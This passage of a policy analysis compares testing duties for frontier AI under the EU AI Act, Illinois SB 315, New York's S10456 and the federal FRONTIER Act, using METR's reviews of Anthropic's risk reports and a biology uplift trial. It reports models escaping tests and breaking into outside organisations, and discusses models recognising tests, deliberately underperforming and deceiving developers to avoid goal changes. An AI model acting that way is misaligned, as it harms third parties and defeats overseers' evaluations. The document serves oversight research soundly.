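The Act has a different testing rule for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit each system's intended purpose.

For example, the maker of a recruitment tool might decide that the tool's rejection rates for equally qualified men and women must differ by no more than two percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the tool rejected half of each group in the test, the maker would need about 3,400 applicants of each sex to show this. A test that large is feasible because employers have plenty of old applications.

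Article 9 does not specify who defines the metric and the threshold. In practice the provider does, because testing is part of the risk management system that the provider must set up, so the rule is less performance-based than it sounds. A harmonised standard could later narrow the provider's choice, and the Commission or a national authority could object that a threshold did not suit the tool's purpose. The Act sets no numerical thresholds for these tests, but it requires the provider to choose one before testing. A provider that ran the test, saw a gap of four points and then chose a threshold of five would be in breach, and the dates in its files could be used to prove this.

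The rule produces a numerical pass mark, but it is still management-based because the provider sets that mark. In most cases, the provider also checks its own compliance. Independent bodies take part mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already need outside certification.

Unlike Article 9, Article 55 does not require companies to set thresholds in advance, and the Code requires this only of companies that follow it. One reason may be that a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. A recruitment tool has one purpose and its mistakes appear in ordinary use, while the worst harm from a frontier model might come from a user its developer did not anticipate. The Code's risk tiers are meant to provide some of the benefit of Article 9 by tying a threshold to a danger instead of a purpose.

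#### Changes under the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply to most systems from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an analysis by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

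The second recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the delay. The delay shows that when an outside body sets the content of a testing duty, legislators may postpone the duty if that body is slow. This problem did not arise for general-purpose models because the Code was ready before enforcement began. The Omnibus does not appear to have changed the testing duty in Article 55.

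The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office a larger role. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the office now has sole responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group develops both, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and certain high-risk uses. The same officials can therefore examine both a developer's model and the chatbot it builds on that model, where a search tool or a weak filter may change the risk.

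The Omnibus also added a performance-based rule on AI systems. A provider may not sell a system if non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

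This ban is loosely worded, like New York's abandoned ban on unreasonably dangerous models, and "sufficiently" leaves much open to dispute. But regulators can enforce it more easily, because they can check whether a system produces forbidden images and do not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from a proxy test.

### The AI Office's power to test models itself

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It acts through the AI Office, which can start by asking a provider for documents. If the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model.

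The Act established a scientific panel of independent experts, which can vote by simple majority to alert the Commission to a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert allows the Commission to request information, conduct evaluations and request measures. An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as one with systemic risk, which brings it under Article 55.

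The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details of these evaluations. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, and this access can match or exceed that of the provider's employees. The provider may not impose technical limits that seriously interfere with the evaluation.

The Commission can also require the provider to stop logging evaluators' activity. This prevents the provider from collecting the test questions and training its next model to answer them safely. A model could still recognise that it is being tested, but evaluators with access to the weights could try other approaches, such as training the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

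The evaluation could therefore provide the second test that the outcome-setting measures need. It would also let the AI Office judge a provider's methods without relying on the provider's description. The Nimrod safety case received no such independent check, since the adviser approved it without reading the reports behind it.

Staffing will limit how often the office can do this. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. If providers released 36 covered models a year, each person would have to examine one model for biological, cyber, manipulation and loss-of-control risks. The office will have to choose a few models to examine and rely on documents for the rest.

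The Commission can appoint independent experts to help with evaluations. When it does, it must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months, though such a contract does not automatically exclude the expert. This protects evaluations from conflicts of interest, but it could also make experts harder to find, since developers hire many of the best testers.

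#### Measures and fines

If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can order temporary measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. These measures require both initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage.

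This is more than California or New York can do, but it isn't approval regulation. A provider can release its model unless the Commission intervenes, so the Commission has to notice any problem and make the case for intervening.

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with $20 billion in revenue would face a maximum fine of about $600 million, which is three times the cost of the imagined $200 million delay. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation.

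The Commission can fine a provider for breaking Article 55, giving wrong information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a requested measure. The provider has at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings. The Commission takes Code commitments into account when it sets a fine, which gives companies another reason to sign.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

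### The first enforcement actions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in dealings with the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative and thinks the requests show that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

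Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in October that the requests dealt with issues such as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". External evaluation concerns the outside testing that the Code requires, so the office is already examining both whether and how providers test.

The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. It could receive reports from outside red-teamers, whom California's whistleblower protections do not cover. The channel does not by itself protect anyone from retaliation, however.

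The Commission took a sharper public tone after the summer's security incidents, in which models escaped from tests and broke into outside organisations. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that providers should "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control.

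Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. One case concerns the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face. The other concerns an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations without permission. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin relies on Euronews for this and had not confirmed it independently. The Commission does not appear to have fined either company or ordered a measure against it by early December.

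#### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

The investigations may depend on the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that the Act therefore does not cover testing. If they are right, a developer could run a dangerous experiment on an unreleased model without breaching Article 55, even if the model attacked another company.

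The wording of Article 55 supports the broader view that some duties apply before a model's release. Clause (b) requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. The Code also asks signatories to assess risk throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at chosen points before release. Both provisions would achieve less if every duty began at release.

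The lawyers answer that "development" could refer to the past development of a model that the provider later releases, such as a decision to train it on dangerous biological data. On that reading, the clause still has a purpose but does not apply to a model that the provider never releases.

If a model was already on the European market when it escaped from a test, the exception would be much harder to use. Cornelißen reports that the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU.

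If the exception is broad, a provider could legally use a model internally for months and postpone the evaluation in clause (a) until just before release. SB 53 at least requires large developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use. If the exception is narrow, the AI Office could examine how a provider evaluates and contains a model during training, when there may still be time to change it.

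## Audits, minimum standards and licensed verifiers

The EU's AI Office can demand a developer's records and test its models, but California and New York give no outsider the job of checking whether a developer's plan works. Legislators tried to fill that gap in 2026. Illinois passed a law requiring yearly audits, a New York senator proposed minimum standards for plans, and a bill in Congress combined both ideas with licensed private verifiers.

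### Compliance and adequacy

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that had criticised SB 53 for requiring so little of a framework, published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law. It separates compliance checks, on whether a developer follows its own framework, from adequacy checks, on whether the framework meets minimum federal standards. ARI would let private verifiers help with compliance checks once enough good ones exist. It would never let the government delegate adequacy checks, because it considers deciding what is good enough a matter of public policy.

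The same company can pass one check and fail the other. In the SB 53 example, Alder and Birch each released a model without running the laboratory troubleshooting tasks. Alder had promised to run them, while Birch had promised only to test "where appropriate".

| Check | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance: did it follow its plan? | Fails, because it skipped a promised test | Passes, if its staff decided that no test was appropriate |
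| Adequacy: is the plan good enough? | Probably passes | Fails |

Birch's auditor could read every email, interview all the staff and correctly conclude that Birch had kept its promises. Anyone who saw only the two audit results would think Birch was the safer company. California's workplace inspectors had a similar problem with safety programmes that companies adopted as a formality.

Compliance audits can also discourage careful promises. If an audit raises the Attorney General's chance of discovering a skipped test from 10% to 90%, Alder's lawyers have a stronger reason to delete the test from Alder's framework, while Birch's framework has no such test to delete. Audits therefore work better when the law also sets a minimum for every framework.

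ARI's adequacy check depends on someone writing that minimum first. Otherwise, the check is an expert's opinion. A written standard turns much of it into a comparison between two documents, which is easier but only as good as the standard. ARI wants the regulator to draw on developers' commitments, government testing and independent research, and to revise the standards regularly without ever lowering the margin of safety. A developer that demonstrated a better safeguard could prompt a stricter rule for everyone. That might discourage a company from disclosing an expensive new safeguard, though a company with a cheap one might welcome the stricter rule.

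ARI also wants examiners both to test models and to inspect companies, since either method alone can miss a failure. Examiners can learn from a test that a model has crossed a danger threshold while its developer did nothing, and from an inspection that the developer never ran the test.

### What auditors judge in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Its framework duties follow SB 53's ten topics almost word for word. Those duties and the audit requirement start on 1 January 2028.

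The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party each year to audit "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, which covers frameworks, transparency reports and public statements about risk. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend ways to improve compliance. The Act does not require the auditor to assess whether the developer's thresholds are low enough or its tests good enough.

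An auditor could still comment on the quality of testing, because the audit report must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real power. If Birch's head of product wants the release and also decides whether a test is appropriate, the auditor can point that out.

Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose Birch announces that its model poses little biological risk, and its only evidence is a test in which the model refused every question. An auditor would have to consider whether the announcement was misleading. Under the Act, Birch could defend itself by arguing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

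The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but may not make the payment depend on the result, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to work on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Attorney General is entitled only to the redacted version, so officials may need to open an investigation to see the rest.

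A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. An unfavorable audit carries no penalty, but it could give the Attorney General evidence that the developer broke a promise. California has to get such evidence from whistleblowers or journalists. The audit makes a breach easier to find without changing what counts as one. SB 315 remains a light management-based law because the developer still writes most of the standard that the auditor applies.

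### Minimum standards in New York's S10456

Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the RAISE Act's sponsors, introduced S10456 in the New York State Senate on 15 May 2026, and it went to the Committee on Internet and Technology. The bill would order DIGIT, the state's AI office, to require frameworks to meet "minimum standards in order to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". DIGIT would have to adopt the rules by 1 July 2028 and then review them every year.

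DIGIT's existing rulemaking power probably doesn't extend to the quality of tests. S10456 would settle that doubt and turn an option into a duty.

S10456 also brings back the word "unreasonable" from the ban that Governor Hochul had removed. The ban left developers to work out what the word meant, but S10456 would require the regulator to define it in specific rules before any developer could be in violation. This answers much of Hochul's complaint that the original was not specific enough.

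The bill lets DIGIT choose the type of regulation. The office could require every framework to include a test of a model version that does not refuse requests, which would be a prescriptive rule. It could require further safeguards before the release of any model that scores above 50% on a named test, which would combine a performance standard with a prescribed test. Or it could require developers to justify each threshold in writing, which would add detail to the planning duty. In all three cases, developers would still write and follow their own plans, but the regulator would write part of the content.

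DIGIT would have to consider industry best practices, other jurisdictions' laws, and national and international standards. It would also have to consult developers, academics, civil society and the Attorney General. If it relied mostly on industry practice, it would repeat its gaps. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 plans and found that even the best parts of them combined met only about half of the criteria. A yearly review may also be too slow for tests that quickly become too easy for new models, as Cybench did.

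### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would apply three layers of checks to the largest developers. The details here are from the July 2026 text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), which a committee could still rewrite. In August, ARI described Congress as weighing many competing measures.

| Layer | Developers covered | Who judges | What they judge |
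|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirements for frameworks | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department, who also writes the requirements | Whether the framework meets them |
| Yearly compliance audit | The same | An independent third party | Whether the developer followed its framework |
| Continuing assessment | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | A licensed independent verification organisation | Whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level |

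The first layer resembles S10456 but sets a much shorter deadline of 180 days for writing the rules. The second resembles the Illinois audit but covers only the developer's framework, not its public statements. This narrower scope could matter because Illinois will let developers comply through a federal law only if the federal audits are at least substantially equivalent to its own.

The licensed verifiers in the third layer have no counterpart in California, New York or Illinois. They would judge whether a model is safe enough, a judgment all three states leave to its developer.

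#### An outcome standard with private measurement

Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account the probability and size of both. This is a performance standard for the model, so broad that it is close to a general duty.

Congress would set the result, and private verifiers would work out how to measure it. An organisation applying for a licence would submit a plan describing its benchmarks, metrics and methods and how it would keep them up to date. The under secretary could license the organisation only after finding every element of the plan adequate. Once licensed, a verifier could replace an outdated test without waiting for a new regulation. Hadfield and Clark proposed a similar system in *Regulatory Markets*, where governments set outcomes and licensed private regulators compete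 to achieve them.

The weakness is that nobody can yet measure the result. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and could contribute to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 2%. One verifier estimates the chance at 1% and passes the model, while another estimates it at 3% and fails it. No record of past catastrophes could show which is right, so the outcome may depend on which verifier the developer hired.

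The standard could also allow a lot of risk. A 2% yearly risk of catastrophe amounts to about an 18% chance of at least one in ten years. If the model became twice as useful, the acceptable risk would double.

The definition also does not clearly require a safeguard that is obviously worth its cost. Suppose the model's benefits already outweigh its risk, but its expected harm is $10 billion a year and a $50 million filter would halve it. The definition might not require the filter, whereas a standard that compared the cost of each further safeguard with the harm it prevents would.

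Even so, the bill would make someone outside the firm consider a trade-off that companies rarely state in their plans. A verifier would also have to count the full $1 trillion, including the part the developer would not have to pay because of bankruptcy.

#### When a model falls short

A verifier would send a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Each report would list any deficiencies and recommended corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that response was adequate. The developer would have to publish a redacted version of the report.

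A developer that refused access or did not respond would risk a penalty of $1 million for each day of the violation. Penalties for a 200-day violation could reach $200 million, the same as the cost of the delayed release in earlier examples. But the bill's list of penalised violations covers procedural failures, such as not hiring a verifier or not answering its reports, and does not include releasing a model whose risks outweigh its benefits. The under secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might fill this gap, but that requirement appears among the rules for verifiers.

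The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A model that failed the verifier's assessment could therefore stay on the market if no catastrophe seemed close. The outcome standard would then work much like a disclosure rule, because officials and the public would learn of the failure but the developer would decide what to do about it.

Verifiers would face a more direct sanction, because the bill requires the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified do not meet the standard, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer then ignored. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict. But unless a catastrophe happened, the under secretary could discover a verifier's mistake only by having someone repeat the assessment, which the bill allows the under secretary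 to order but does not require.

The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits unless a victim can prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection may be necessary to attract verifiers, since a single lawsuit could bankrupt one. ARI accepts limited protection while the government does the main examinations, but thinks it should be reduced once safety depends mainly on private examinations.

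### What outside reviewers have found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already done something close to an adequacy check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026, argued that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

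Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

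Jurkovic and colleagues asked whether the methods in Anthropic's report would reveal a danger if there were one, a question nobody asked about the Nimrod's safety case. A compliance auditor might have confirmed only that Anthropic wrote the report it had promised. However, the reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight".

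According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the same risk report disclosed that Anthropic had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in the classifiers that protect against chemical and biological misuse. An auditor who tested the classifiers every year might have found the gap sooner, though one who only read the paperwork probably would not have.

METR had much deeper access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from automated AI research were low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. If a binding framework had required safeguards at that threshold, a compliance auditor would have had to decide whether the models had crossed it. Compliance checks can therefore involve scientific questions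 as difficult as those in an adequacy check.

Reviews can also change what a company publishes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later issued an updated review to cover revisions it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

Preparing for an outside review can also reveal problems before the reviewer reads anything. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling material for METR found a set of transcripts the search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others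 of similar severity.

### Access and redaction

The October review depended on Anthropic's consent at every stage. The company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, though it did neither.

Anthropic offered METR better terms that same month. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings but cannot veto the team's conclusions.

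Redaction can remove much of what a reader needs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

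METR had access to far more information for this assessment than for the October review, but readers of its report have to take more on trust. Giving a regulator the right to see the full version would solve part of this problem. The FRONTIER Act would give the under secretary and the Attorney General access to a verifier's unredacted report, and let officials challenge redactions they consider too broad.

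### Whether outsiders can do the job

#### Independence

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks the rules that apply to accountants would probably force METR to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

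METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence that its reviews have some value despite these ties. It does not show what METR would do if its findings threatened a major release or if Anthropic threatened to end the arrangement.

A law can protect an auditor's access more easily than it can address personal ties between auditors and company staff. Illinois will require developers to give auditors access, so a company that dislikes its auditor's questions cannot respond by cutting off access, though it could hire a different auditor the following year. The state's ban on financial interests would not cover an auditor who shares a house with someone at the company.

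ARI proposes stronger protections. Developers would pay fees into a fund that the regulator controls, and no verifier could earn more than a fixed share of its revenue from one developer. Verifiers would rotate, and the law would restrict staff moves between verifiers and developers. In the plan's final phase, two verifiers would examine each area of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. A large difference between their findings would trigger a review, so a developer would gain less from choosing a lenient verifier.

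The FRONTIER Act leaves most of this to regulations. It requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and directs the under secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, but it lets developers choose their verifiers.

#### Expertise

Anthropic says evaluators need both expertise and independence, but strict independence rules make it harder to find qualified people. Those who know how to draw out a model's hidden abilities have often worked for a developer or have friends who do.

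The number of organisations is growing. Besides METR, Anthropic works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise Illinois will require. That may be enough time for compliance audits, which resemble work auditors already do in other industries, but judging whether a biology threshold is low enough takes rarer skills.

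ARI thinks no healthy market for verifiers exists yet and would have the government do all the examinations at first. Private verifiers would join only in risk areas where the regulator had certified that enough were available, and the government would always keep a share of the work. This plan doesn't depend on a market developing, but the government would have to hire the same scarce experts, as the EU's small evaluation unit does.

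The FRONTIER Act depends much more on the market. The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the under secretary licensed the first one with the capacity to take a client. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin, and the largest developers would be subject only to the minimum requirements and the compliance audit.

#### Test methods

Independent experts also need tests that work. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguish between its strongest models. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access.

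Poor tests weaken some checks more than others. Even without settled science, an auditor can find that a developer skipped a promised test or tested only a version of the model that refuses every question. A reviewer can conclude that the evidence is too weak to support a company's claim, as Jurkovic and colleagues did. Certifying that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk is much harder, because it requires estimating that risk.

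If tests cannot settle whether a model is safe, the law has to specify whether the developer may continue in the meantime. ARI suggests that the developer should stop further development or deployment until any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate is resolved. A disagreement between experts could then cause a long delay, and a cautious examiner would have a great deal of power. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could continue unless the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, so the public would bear the risk while the experts disagreed.

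## Choosing a type for a given test

How much a law can fix in advance depends on how good the tests are, and some dangers are much easier to test for than others. A legislature can therefore choose a type of rule for each testing duty instead of one type for all of frontier AI. Five questions help with the choice:

1. Do testers agree on a method? If independent teams run the same test and get similar scores, the law can prescribe that test.
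2. Does the result predict harm? If so, the law can set a pass mark. If not, a bad score is a reason to look more closely but a weak reason to ban a release.
3. How much do developers differ? The more they differ, the more a common test will miss, and the stronger the case for letting each write its own plan.
4. What can the regulator judge? Almost anyone can count the questions in a file, but only a specialist can tell a searching plan from an empty one.
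5. How fast do the other answers change? This affects where the details belong. An agency can usually replace a list of tests faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

| Answers | Type they favour |
|---|---|
| Testers agree on a method, and its result predicts harm | Performance-based: a pass mark for the model, with a prescribed test |
| Testers agree on a method, but its result predicts harm poorly | Prescriptive for the test, with the release decision left to the developer's plan |
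| Testers use different methods, but the regulator can check the result itself | Performance-based, with the method left to the developer |
| Neither the method nor the result is reliable, but the regulator can judge a plan | Management-based |
| Neither is reliable, and the regulator cannot yet judge a plan | Disclosure, with access for outside reviewers |

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, ask similar questions to decide how specific a requirement should be. They also ask whether developers' incentives match the public interest. They find that a mismatch can be a reason to choose either principles or rules, because a company that wants to cut corners will interpret a vague principle in its own favor but will also look for loopholes in a precise rule.

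### Help with biological weapons

Developers can no longer argue that a model is safe because it knows less biology than experts do. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a high score doesn't prove that a novice with the model could do the laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The volunteers had to work out for themselves how to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and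 produce a harmless virus. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%) and producing the virus (18% against 12%), but slightly worse at assembling DNA (16% against 18%). None of these differences was statistically significant. After pooling the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

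The trial is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence about a small one. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its main result is consistent with any change in the success rate from a drop of about ten percentage points with AI to a rise of about seven. That range is too wide to check compliance with the one-point limit imagined for the performance-based clause.

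The trial is also not a worst-case estimate, as Hong and colleagues warn. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. A more skilful user might have got more from the same models, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

METR estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The one-point limit would need about 5,200 volunteers, which would cost about $65 million at the same average cost per volunteer, though some costs would not grow in proportion. Time is a bigger obstacle than money, because developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

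Faster tests can give different results from the laboratory trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares that trial with a study of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two studies used different tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't measure how much computer-based tests overstate AI's benefit. But a legislator can't assume that results from one kind of test will carry over to the other.

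Developers also vary in how they test. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether the company's model gave novices more help than a rival model, Kimi K3, did in planning to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The volunteers did no laboratory work, and Reflection acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant. A regulator could not compare this result with Active Site's.

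Even a perfect trial would not show how much a gain in laboratory skill raises the risk of harm. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold improvement in a future trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak, but this is an informed guess. The threat is also changing. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly carry out some biological design work, and that experts can use them to test many more designs. A trial limited to novices would miss the help that experts get.

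These answers support a management-based duty with a few prescribed procedures. Testers know enough to require a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, but they can't yet say what score makes a release safe.

### Offensive cyber ability

Cyber tests are much closer to the harm they are meant to predict. A tester can copy a company's network onto isolated computers and see whether the model breaks in. The result is usually clear, and the tests don't require recruiting volunteers or waiting for cells to grow. The break-ins by models under test in summer 2026 also removed much of the doubt that such abilities work outside the laboratory.

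Tests become outdated quickly, as Cybench did in about 18 months. A statute should therefore describe the ability that matters, such as taking over a typical company network without human help, and let the regulator choose and replace the tests. The regulator could keep the tests secret.

This pattern favours a performance-based rule, but a high score shouldn't automatically mean a ban. The ability that lets a criminal find a flaw also lets the software's owner find and fix it first. A high score could instead limit release to defenders, like the restricted access that OpenAI and Anthropic gave to some models in June 2026. Such a rule would work less well for models that anyone can download.

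A model might also detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. A successful break-in is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one, and the regulator should treat a low score with caution.

### Loss of control

Tests for loss of control are the least mature. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites preliminary experiments suggesting that advanced models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed. Researchers disagree about whether the experiments predict how models will behave in ordinary use. Dangerous tendencies may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

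A biology test can still measure a model's knowledge if the model cooperates, but a deception test has to work on a model that may be trying to defeat it. If an honest model and a skilled deceiver would both pass 99% of the time, the developer learns almost nothing from a pass about which one it has.

A regulator can still judge a developer's argument, as METR's reviewers did with Anthropic's report on misalignment. This favours a management-based duty with deep access for outside reviewers. The developer would have to explain what evidence would reveal a problem, how it monitors its models and what it would do if the monitoring failed.

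The law can also require developers to respond to specific events. If a model escapes its test environment or disables its monitoring, the developer might have to stop the experiment, preserve the records and notify the regulator within a day. Regulators and developers could apply this rule without an agreed scale for measuring misalignment.

The three duties compare as follows in late 2026:

| Question | Biological weapons | Offensive cyber ability | Loss of control |
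|---|---|---|---|
| Do testers agree on a method? | Partly; practice ranges from quizzes to laboratory trials | Largely, for the type of task | No |
| Does the result predict harm? | Poorly for quizzes, better for trials | Fairly well for ability, less well for damage | Unknown |
| Do developers differ? | Yes, especially in safeguards | Less in testing than in control over users | Yes, especially in how they use models internally |
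| What can the regulator judge? | Procedures and the quality of plans | Results of its own tests | Whether the evidence supports the developer's argument |
| How fast do the answers change? | Models quickly, laboratory skills slowly | Very quickly | Quickly, with no settled starting point |
| Type favoured | Management-based, with prescribed procedures | Performance-based, with tests the regulator can replace | Management-based, with reports and action after incidents |

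### Starting with principles and adding rules

The answers in the table will change, so a law needs a way to change with them. Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers start by requiring developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level. At this stage, they want regulators and independent third parties to closely oversee how developers follow the principles, and governments to urgently hire people who can judge the results. They recommend making the rules more specific as good practice emerges and regulators gain expertise.

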